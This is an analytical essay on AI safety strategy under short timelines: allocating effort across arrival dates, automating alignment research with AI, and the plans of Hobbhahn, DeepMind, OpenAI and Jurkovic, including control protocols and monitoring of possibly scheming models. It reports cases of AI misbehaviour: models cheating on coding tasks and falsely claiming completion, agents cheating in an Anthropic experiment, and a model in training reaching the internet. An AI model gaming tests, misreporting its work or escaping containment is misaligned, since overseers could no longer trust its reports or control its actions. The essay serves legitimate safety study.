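After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, Ord assumed there was no time to write another, but now thinks that was a mistake. Ord estimates a one-in-five chance that AI will arrive during the five years a book takes, which reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

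The discount is larger when leverage is included. By Greenblatt's estimates, about 66% of decision importance falls after the end of 2031, when a book begun now would start to matter. Levin's multipliers reduce that to about 38%, so the book would have to do 2.6 times as much good per year to match a project that started working immediately and kept working. Ord accepts that the neglectedness of early work can matter more than the risk of being late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

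Some slow projects meet that standard because their results compound. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to effective charities. For its first few years it would have compared poorly with almost any quicker project, but 17 years after its launch it had more than 10,000 members.

### Is the field hedging or betting?

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do much more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone past hedging and are now betting on it. Whether a split of effort is a hedge or a bet depends on the weights. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, as Ord thinks, and early work has three times the leverage, the best split under logarithmic returns puts about 43% of effort on those five years. A field that put 70% there would be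 betting in Ord's view, but would be close to the right split for someone who used Levin's weights and square-root returns.

Ord's evidence is that calls for short-timeline work are far more common than calls for long-timeline work, but Ord admits not knowing how the field actually divides its effort. Dickens has the opposite impression, given in a review of the field that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned before the 2026 midterm elections. Dickens thinks the large majority of safety work is most useful if AI is more than 15 or 20 years away, and that short-timeline work would be neglected even if AI had only a 10% chance of arriving early. Dickens's main reason is that research receives far more money than advocacy. By one estimate from LinkedIn data, there are three times as many AI governance researchers as governance advocates.

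Both views can be true if people talk about 2028 but keep doing research that will mature in the 2030s. But Dickens's evidence is also indirect, because research can pay off quickly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), for example, describes "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers build monitoring tools for immediate use, using simple methods for looking inside a model.

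Nobody appears to have counted how many people or how much money the field devotes to each possible arrival date. Delaney suggested that somebody do so, and a reader proposed a grid with interventions as rows, periods as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Existing counts sort the field by subject or organisation, so they allow only a crude test.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 600 full-time staff in technical safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. If evaluations, safeguards against untrustworthy models and the monitoring of models' reasoning count as work for early arrival, and theoretical research counts as work for late arrival, the technical organisations active in 2025 have about 115 people on early work and about 12 on late work. This is weak evidence that the field is betting on early arrival, because nearly four-fifths of the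 technical staff work in areas that could be useful in either case. The list also gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 safety staff it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, objected that the list misses a lot of safety research in academia, where slow work is probably most common.

Funding is even harder to sort by arrival date. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expects to give about $40 million, aims to fill urgent gaps quickly. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million, builds safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia, and Delaney thinks policy work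 in China and in middle powers matters more if AI comes later. Together these two funders provide less than a tenth of the total. Coefficient Giving has one team planning specifically for short timelines, while its other AI teams work by theme and hedge across dates. It also considers most of its work worth doing even if timelines are long. That is the best evidence against Ord's suspicion, though Coefficient Giving does not publish how much each team spends preparing for each date.

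The kind of project people choose is a poor guide to when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Ord lists founding an organisation among the slow projects that suit long timelines, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a grantmaking team that put more effort into creating new organisations because its timelines had shortened and critical gaps remained.

The only survey that asked about pace is old and small. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts whether the field should sprint for the next year or two or pace itself, and 19 replied. About eight favoured pacing because they expected leverage to stay high for 5 to 10 years, while four or five thought the next one or two years were especially important. The field was probably not betting on early arrival then, but nobody can show whether it is now.

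### Work that helps in more than one scenario

The derivation above treats each piece of work as useful in only one period, which is plainly false. If a fraction *c* of the value of early-aimed work carries over to later arrival, and nothing carries over in the other direction, logarithmic returns give an early share of weight ÷ (1 − *c*), up to a maximum of 100%. Treating everything from 2029 onwards as one period, the share changes quickly:

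| Value that early-aimed work keeps if AI comes later | Share of effort for arrival before 2029 |
|---|---|
| −25% (the work does harm) | 35% |
| 0% | 44% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 56% or more | 100% |

The early share falls again if late-aimed work keeps some of its value when AI arrives early. If early-aimed work keeps half its value in the late case and late-aimed work keeps a quarter in the early case, the early share is 69%. So two people who agree on the forecast and on leverage could still disagree a great deal about the split if they estimate transfer differently.

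Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer better to long ones than the reverse. The reason is that a short project finishes sooner, so it leaves behind a tool, a law or a trained team that may still be useful in 2035, while a five-year book would be unfinished if AI arrived in its second year. Dickens found some historical support in a brief reading of the literature on regulation, where weak early laws led to stronger ones more often than not, as with environmental protection, though there were also counterexamples.

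But Ord's picture of 2035 shows how short-timeline work can lose its value. A tool that monitors what a model writes while reasoning is useless if later systems don't reason in words. Good relationships with officials may end when they leave office. Ord also worries that companies will sacrifice their principles to please the current administration, and that safety advocates will do the same to please the leading companies. Both groups could end up worse off if power changes hands.

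Greenblatt is probably right about short gaps between possible arrival dates. Most work aimed at 2028 would still help in 2030, when many of the same people and methods will be around. Over ten years or more, skills and institutions should keep more of their value than anything built for particular models or politicians. An early project that trains people is therefore a better hedge than one that produces only a report on this year's models.

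### What one person should do

A field should spread its effort across possible arrival dates, but most of its members should specialise. Returns diminish for the field because the most useful jobs fill up first. For one person, returns often rise with effort, since half a doctorate is worth much less than half of a whole one. Someone who gave a quarter of each week to each of the four periods would be bad at all of them. As Wiblin reports it, Ord's preferred solution is for the field to ensure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date while individuals specialise. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior position over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first.

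Spreading effort only works if people pay attention to what others are doing. If a thousand people each look at the same weights and choose the heaviest period, they will all prepare for arrival before 2029, just as if returns were constant. If returns are logarithmic, the value of adding a person to a period depends on the period's weight divided by the share of effort it already gets. Suppose 70% of the field were already preparing for arrival before 2029, which has a weight of 44%. The remaining 30% would be covering periods with a combined weight of 56%, and the next person would do about three times as much good by joining them. Someone more than three times as effective at early work as at later work would still do more good in the early period.

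Specialising also means accepting that some people will spend years on projects that AI overtakes. Ord notes that people dread feeling like a "chump" when this happens, but that the feeling isn't evidence of a bad decision. Some projects in a well-spread portfolio are bound to fail, because they are planned for different arrival dates and those dates can't all be right.

### Recognising a bad portfolio

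A portfolio that covers many subjects can still depend on a few shared assumptions. Ten organisations might work on evaluations, monitoring, company policy and lobbying, but all depend on today's leading companies, on models that reason in readable English and on officials who will leave office in January 2029. A change in any one of these could make all ten fail. A funder can check for this by recording when each grant should produce results and which assumption, if false, would make it fail. If most of the money depends on the same assumption, the next grant should go to work that would still succeed if that assumption were false.

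Having nothing ready by a plausible early date is just as bad. Even Ord gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years of March 2026. A field whose first results were due in 2031 would have nothing to offer if that happened, and it would probably also miss the most likely arrival dates in the AI Futures Project's November forecasts.

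## What to do now and what to leave until AI can help

A team that knows which arrival date it is preparing for still has to decide what to do first. Normally it would start with whatever takes longest, but work that takes a person a year in 2026 might take an AI system a few days in 2028. Safety researchers can work on the problems directly now, or prepare for a period, possibly a short one, in which AI does much of the research.

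### The older theory of timing

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gave one strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what it will look like or what would help. Someone who spent a decade on one way of making AI safe might discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research later.

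Other work gains from an early start. Ord's examples were changing a field's direction, building lasting skills or influence, and recruiting people who recruit others. He thought starting early might make work on direction or growth ten times as valuable. Research with many successive steps also needs a head start, though Ord was least sure about this, and the business examples he knew suggested a couple of years at most. He advised the field to devote more of the next decade to direction and growth, and to leave more of the research on specific risks until afterward. That decade ended in 2024, and Ord was relying on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, so anyone who now expects it around 2030 has even less reason to delay research on specific risks.

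Cotton-Barratt (*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, 2015) pointed out that nobody knows when the work will be needed, and that the case of AI arriving early is more neglected. To see how much this matters, Cotton-Barratt compared an extra unit of work aimed at "AI soon" (within 20 years of 2015) with one aimed at "AI later" (in the 50 years after that).

The first model assumes that people have very little idea how hard the problem is. That implies logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to all the work the problem will receive:

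value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (*p*<sub>soon</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>later</sub>) × (*n*<sub>soon</sub> ÷ *n*<sub>later</sub>) × (*r*<sub>later</sub> ÷ *r*<sub>soon</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total work done on the problem by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work for early arrival was about three times as valuable even though early arrival was much less likely.

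The second model assumes that work attracts more work. Adding 1% to all the work ever done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on, so the important quantity is the work already done. The median estimate was that "AI later" had received three times as much work as "AI soon". Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, which makes work for late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Both suggest that work for late arrival should mainly aim to attract more people.

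The probabilities have changed a lot since then. The "soon" period ends in 2035, and Greenblatt thinks AI R&D is as likely as not to be fully automated by early 2031. If full automation is close enough to Cotton-Barratt's threshold, the first ratio is at least 1 rather than 0.22, and the two models give at least 15 and at least 3, so both now favour work for early arrival. But the other inputs are just as old, and much of the research since 2015 has been on systems like today's, which would lower the second result.

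Neither model includes AI that does the research. Suppose AI systems eventually do 99 times as much work on a problem as people do. The total is then 100 times the human work alone, and on Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns, an extra year of human work is worth a hundredth as much as it would be without AI. This is the best argument for leaving a problem to AI, but it holds only if the AI's research is good and arrives in time.

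### AI researchers that people can trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case for relying on such research in two 2025 essays. *AI for AI safety* argued for directing the labour of frontier AI systems towards safety. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* applied the idea to alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue what people intend. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

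If people could work out how to make a superintelligence safe, they could also build an alignment MVP, an AI that can be trusted to do alignment research, since a safe superintelligence would itself be one. A weaker AI would probably be enough, so people might manage to build an MVP even if they can't make a superintelligence safe themselves. They can therefore leave much of the work on superintelligence to AI and concentrate on building AIs they can trust to do it. Carlsmith sees alternatives, such as a long global pause or alignment turning out to be easy, but thinks it unwise to count on any of them.

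How much research can be left to AI depends on how easily people can judge the results. Some research aims to improve a measurement, such as how often a model deceives its users. Other research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, which has a poor record of producing agreement. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with the model's help.

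In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that people would notice when automated alignment research goes wrong. Their objection holds even if no AI is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a large set of AI-written papers can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

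A made-up example shows how much weaker the evidence is when papers share an assumption. Suppose the odds that the next model is scheming start out even, and each of ten papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the final risk is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is, the risk is about 5%. A reviewer who found no errors in any of the papers could still underestimate the risk by a factor of fifty. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but here a company might discover it by releasing a dangerous model.

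This objection applies most strongly to letting AI decide whether its successor is safe, and less to using AI for experiments that people can repeat. But Bowkis and colleagues note that even those experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for. Carlsmith agrees that judging overall safety is partly conceptual. People should therefore expect to keep making that judgement themselves for longest, which makes it a poor choice of work to leave until AI can help.

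### What people have to finish first

People need good evidence that an AI isn't scheming before they hand research to it, and that evidence has to come from people or weaker models. Carlsmith's fallback is to use suspected schemers only for work that people can check very strictly, an option Carlsmith calls scary and would want to be temporary. Ordinary cheating is already common, though it is mostly easy to catch for now. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

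Methods for checking AI's work also take time to develop. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving a model the notes from a research project that finished after the model's training cutoff, then comparing how it continues the work with what the human researchers found. They also propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a set of papers and another team look for them. Both exercises are possible with today's models, and they would show which kinds of error get past reviewers before anything important depends on those reviews.

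Automated safety research also needs compute, which the companies control. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that companies commit a fixed share of their compute to this research, or use each new model on safety for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Such a promise is probably easier to get before a company is racing to use the same chips for its next model. Funders may also want to save money for when AI can do safety research. The same post recommends writing detailed research proposals, publishing failed experiments, and building research pipelines that can use a new model as soon as it comes out. Alignment is a young field, so an AI system told only to "make AI safe" would have few examples to learn from.

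Carlsmith concedes that people can start automating too early and waste months on something the next model would have made easy. That is a good reason to build pipelines that don't depend on one model.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much time will pass between the first AIs that can do useful safety research and AI that people can no longer control. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI announced that it had met its September 2026 goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. If those dates mark the beginning and end of the best period for supervised AI research, that period lasts 18 months. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts allow for a gap of less than a year between a superhuman AI researcher and AI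 that beats top experts at virtually everything. Slower AI development would give people more time, which Carlsmith thinks would remain extremely valuable even with automated researchers.

### The work that AI can't speed up

Suppose AI can't speed up 30% of a project but does the rest 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 100 = 0.307 of the original time, so it runs about 3.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would speed it up only about 3.3 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

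| Share of the project AI can't speed up | Overall speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

The slow share might include people reading results, officials reaching decisions, or experiments that have to wait for earlier ones. More computers don't always help with those experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) explain in *TasteVal* that a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results.

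Suppose a project would need ten years at today's pace, including three years of work that AI can't speed up. Even if AI did the other seven years' work 100 times faster, the project would take about 3.1 years, too long for an 18-month window. If people finished those seven years of work beforehand, the project would still need three more years. If they instead did about a year and seven months of the slow work beforehand, the rest would fit in the window. Each year of slow work done early shortens the remaining time by a year, compared with less than four days for a year of the work AI can speed up.

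Sometimes the slow part has to come last, because people can't check a result before it exists. They can still shorten it, for instance by training reviewers and agreeing in advance on what evidence would be convincing. Cutting the slow share from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the overall speed, a larger gain than any improvement in the AI could produce.

### What AI researchers can already do

TasteVal, released in October 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether AI can choose good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and gave each model up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts from a group of 24 attempted each task under the same conditions,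 and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), needing less than half the computing time to reach the same result. It cost $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

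Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, but none of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the result reflects the tasks more than a weakness peculiar to AI. The models did have some bad habits. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small improvement was just luck, though the best human researchers took care to do this.

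The tasks were easy to score, unlike much of safety research. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the human experts had been able to see their scores, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. The drop still suggests that AI loses some of its advantage when it has to work out for itself what counts as progress.

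Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The human standard is also shaky, since the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

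Results on actual alignment problems are mixed as well. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. In seven days, two human researchers found methods that closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. A team of Claude agents then closed 97% of it in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the gain did not carry over to production models, and the agents sometimes cheated in ways that Anthropic had not expected. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was now designing good tests rather than proposing and carrying out ideas. In August Anthropic reported another experiment, in which Claude trained models to do better on benchmarks for common failures such as deception and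 sycophancy. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, so at least some gains hold outside the original test.

### Whether safety research keeps up

AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. If capabilities research speeds up more, waiting for AI help will leave safety research further behind. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of each, on a scale of 1 to 10, by how much AI could accelerate them. The ratings combine the author's judgement with those of three chatbots, and the author spent about a week on the project. Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

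Feedback is the biggest reason for the gap. Capabilities researchers can usually see whether a change worked, and their areas average 7.5 for feedback, against 3.4 for safety. Safety research has a nearly equal advantage in needing less compute, so extra labour helps it more. The ranking would reverse only if the author had given compute more than twice as much weight. If safety research had equally good feedback, the overall gap would shrink from 1.24 points to less than 0.1.

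The ratings are guesses, but they support Anthropic's practical finding that better tests of safety are among the most useful things people can make now. A bad test could be worse than none, since AI would improve the score without making anything safer. TasteVal adds some urgency. When Jaffe and Sherburn put its growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the share of runs with a self-accelerating takeoff driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, the window will come sooner and probably close faster.

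### Sorting the tasks

The expected gain from doing a task now is its value multiplied by the chance that nobody will otherwise do it well in time. Suppose that chance is 95% for a task with a large slow part and 40% for a task that AI should be able to do later. The second chance isn't zero because there may be too little time to use the AI, or the AI may be untrustworthy. People should then do the slow task first unless the other is more than about 2.4 times as valuable.

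Researchers should do a task now if people need the result before they can safely use AI researchers, or if most of the task is work that AI can't speed up. If AI could do the task but nobody could tell a good answer from a bad one, researchers should work now on ways to check the answers and leave the task itself for later. A task can wait if AI will probably do it well, people can check the result easily, and the answer will still be useful when it comes.

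| Task | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether the first AI researchers are scheming | Do now | People need the answer before they rely on them |
| Getting companies to commit compute to safety research | Do now | Negotiation is slow and may get harder |
| Building tests from finished research projects | Prepare now | They show how far to trust AI's later work |
| Writing research proposals and recording failed experiments | Prepare now | AI researchers will need problems and examples |
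| Tuning a monitoring method against a reliable score | Defer | AI is already good at this, and people can check it |
| Repeating a known experiment on many models | Defer | It is mostly routine engineering |

Theory is the hardest work to schedule, because AI may be slow to help with it and people find it hard to judge. Theory that would help people decide whether to trust the first AIs that do research should be done now. Theory that matters only for superintelligence can more reasonably wait for those AIs, which might continue from whatever people have left unfinished. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't take major conceptual advances, though he doesn't rule out that it will. If his optimism is right, most theory falls into the second group.

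People who defer a task until AI can help are predicting that AI will become good enough at it. They can test this prediction by giving each new model a small piece of the deferred work. If several models in a row fail, people should start doing the work themselves.

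## Plans for transformative AI within a few years

Planning which tasks to finish before AI can help requires estimating when that will be. People who expect AI to take over AI research within two or three years also have to guess which companies will build the systems and how long those companies would wait if a test went badly.

Planners need an expected arrival date to work out which projects can finish in time, and assumptions about developers to work out which advice they will follow. A company that will accept a three-month pause won't follow a proposal that needs a year. There won't be time for every good idea, so planners also have to name the few goals that everything else depends on and rank the rest. Finally, they should say what evidence would make the developers stop. Developers will probably judge that evidence more honestly if they agree on it before they have a finished model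 and a rival close behind.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he imagined a company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan he gives it, as long as the delay is no more than three months. He complained that hardly anyone had published a detailed plan for this situation. One earlier attempt was a 2024 checklist by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which ran from early preparation to life after transformative AI. Hobbhahn thought such lists fell short of what the stakes required, though he accepted that they were not meant as full plans.

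His plan uses 2027 as his median date for an AI that could replace a top researcher at a leading company with no loss of ability, and 2028 for companies to have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He thought that people with later medians should still give this schedule more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to need a plan.

His other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Safety researchers make no major breakthroughs and work with better versions of the tools they had in 2025. Governments sign no major treaties, and nobody agrees to stop racing. The leading AI is still a language model with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. One or a few projects, almost certainly in the United States and under government protection, keep their best models from the public.

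Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals and expects catastrophe by default if developers miss either:

- **Secure model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. If a thief takes them, or the model copies itself out, nobody can guarantee that the developer's safety measures still apply. Hobbhahn asks for at least the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.
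- **A first AI researcher that isn't successfully scheming.** This means the first system that speeds up research a great deal, perhaps tenfold. Developers can meet the goal with a model that has no hidden aims, or by catching or blocking one that does.

Once both goals are met, the company would use its AI mostly for safety research, perhaps doing a century of human work in under a year. This is the handover that Carlsmith's "alignment MVP" would make possible. This use of AI is hard to reconcile with the three-month limit, because a company too worried about rivals to wait four months would have to give most of its best researchers' time to safety. Hobbhahn simply assumes that its leaders would do so.

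Hobbhahn ranks the work in two layers. The indispensable layer contains readable reasoning, monitoring, evaluations, security, a better understanding of scheming, and "control", meaning safeguards meant to work even if the model is scheming. The second layer contains better training methods, openness about safety plans, a safety-first culture, and fundamental research such as interpretability. He puts fundamental research there because he thinks betting on basic science is too risky with two or three years left.

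Part of the ranking depends on whether models keep reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect why the models act. If they do, monitoring is the main defence and control is the backup. If not, the order is reversed. Hobbhahn would accept double the running costs to keep reasoning readable, and up to five times the cost for high-stakes uses. He admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay that either.

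He also admits that he mostly stacks safeguards and hopes they fail at different times. Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, so they protect less than their number suggests. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to measure how often this happens.

The stopping condition is the weakest part of Hobbhahn's plan. He wants a company's leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and to look for it, but he doesn't say what that evidence should be. He also limits the pause to three months. If it took five months to find out why a model was scheming and fix it, the company would start up again with two months of work left to do.

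The first commenter objected that the plan leaves out governments. The commenter thought Hobbhahn's assumption was reasonable, but said it excludes work to make the US government more likely to act, or to act well, such as briefing senior officials and having proposals ready for a crisis. The commenter added that few people had predicted how much ChatGPT would increase official interest in AI. Hobbhahn's plan is therefore best read as covering the case where governments do nothing useful, and it includes no estimate of how likely that is.

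### What the developers have published

Google DeepMind published its own approach to AGI safety in April 2025. Its researchers concentrated on misuse by people and on misalignment. They proposed two defences against misalignment: training the model to have the right aims, and restricting and monitoring it in case the training fails. They considered powerful AI by 2030 plausible, but they looked for measures the company could put in place quickly when needed rather than planning for a particular year. This approach doesn't go out of date when forecasts change, but it is less help to a manager who has two years and must choose which work to cancel.

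OpenAI also plans without a calendar. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company ties its safeguards to stages in a model's life. The Japanese summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the main defences at each stage:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
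| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model moved to internal use can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI reviews both the model and the safeguards before each move. It may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

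OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets a clearer stopping condition than Hobbhahn's, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Under the framework, OpenAI must not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently", and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of their own safety group. The rule for Critical models stopped being hypothetical in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time.

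Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which no plan that caps delay at three months could guarantee.

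OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is better evidence of how much delay a developer will accept. In August, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. 日本時事新聞 reports that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training had found a way onto the internet. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, so Hobbhahn's three months looks about right, or even generous, for work already under way, although a company may hold back a future run for longer. OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong or a model had turned out to be unexpectedly capable, so it is still unknown whether a company would stop for three months because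 of a worrying test result alone.

### From three years to one

Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, has written advice for two timelines, which lets readers see what a shorter one changes. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Jurkovic expected AGI by the end of 2027, defining it as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, written on 13 November 2026, shortly after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Jurkovic said the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

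| | Three years left (December 2024) | One year left (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Find safe ways to hand research to AI | Get developers to slow down sharply or pause within 6–12 months |
| Where to work | Inside AI companies, or advising people with power over them | Persuading companies or California's government |
| Technical work | Control, and ways to tell whether safeguards are good enough | Measurements that a pause would need, and evidence of risk, with some people still on alignment and control |
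| National government | Prepare for it to take near-total control of the companies | Lobby it if a much worse incident happens |

In the earlier post, setting up ways to pause was one job among many. By November 2026 it had become the aim of nearly all the non-technical work and much of the technical work. Shorter timelines explain much of the change, because a six-month delay adds half to a one-year horizon but only a sixth to a three-year one. Slow projects also lose value faster than the horizon shrinks. A new organisation that needs nine months before it achieves anything would have 27 useful months out of 36, but only three out of 12.

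Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on things that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months, and should probably switch. This is much stronger advice than in 2024, when he told people to skip intermediate steps, make a plan for each year and look after their health. It also depends much more on when AGI arrives. In February 2026 he moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less than he expected, even though his benchmark predictions for 2025 had been fairly accurate. He still stood by the earlier recommendations. An edit to the copy of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum shows that by 17 November he had moved his median back to around the end of 2027.

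So his general advice still held when his forecast shifted by two years, in both directions. The November advice probably wouldn't hold up to a shift like that. Somebody who left a ten-year project to lobby for a pause in 2027 would have made a serious mistake if AGI came in 2030, unless the lobbying built something that lasted. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third on the current path. On those odds, a project that takes 18 months would have at most a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. That supports moving many people, but not all, to urgent work.

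One critic of the three-year post asked why anyone would expect to change a future so close, when the outcome was either already settled or could be shifted by 0.1% at most. Jurkovic answered that plenty of research and policy work could still use more people, and that the area is neglected. The 0.1% figure isn't a strong objection, because cutting the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives in expectation.

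Another commenter doubted Jurkovic's claim that every definition of AGI would be met soon after AI could do most remote work. The commenter argued that AI might manage ordinary remote software jobs and still fail at the low-level code that much research needs. If so, a planner who watches for AGI by Jurkovic's definition could begin emergency measures too early. A third critic offered to bet against superintelligence arriving on Jurkovic's schedule. He declined, partly because he couldn't be sure that money or property rights would mean much afterward.

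His November advice has met objections about speed. Moses points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that California bills usually take effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect around Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, unless legislators used a faster route such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Hashim and colleagues also quote, objects instead that people have given up on legislation too easily, and calls it "a terrible plan" to rely on persuading companies to slow down by themselves. Jurkovic would try both companies and California, which is sensible when either could fail, but his preference for companies depends on a guess about how slowly governments move.

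### How the assumptions held up

By December 2026, the leading developers were not what these plans had assumed. Hobbhahn imagined a protected national project with secret models, and in Jurkovic's 2024 story the US government locked down the companies in late 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic instead sold shares to the public that November, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Shareholders could make a long delay harder to accept than either plan allowed for.

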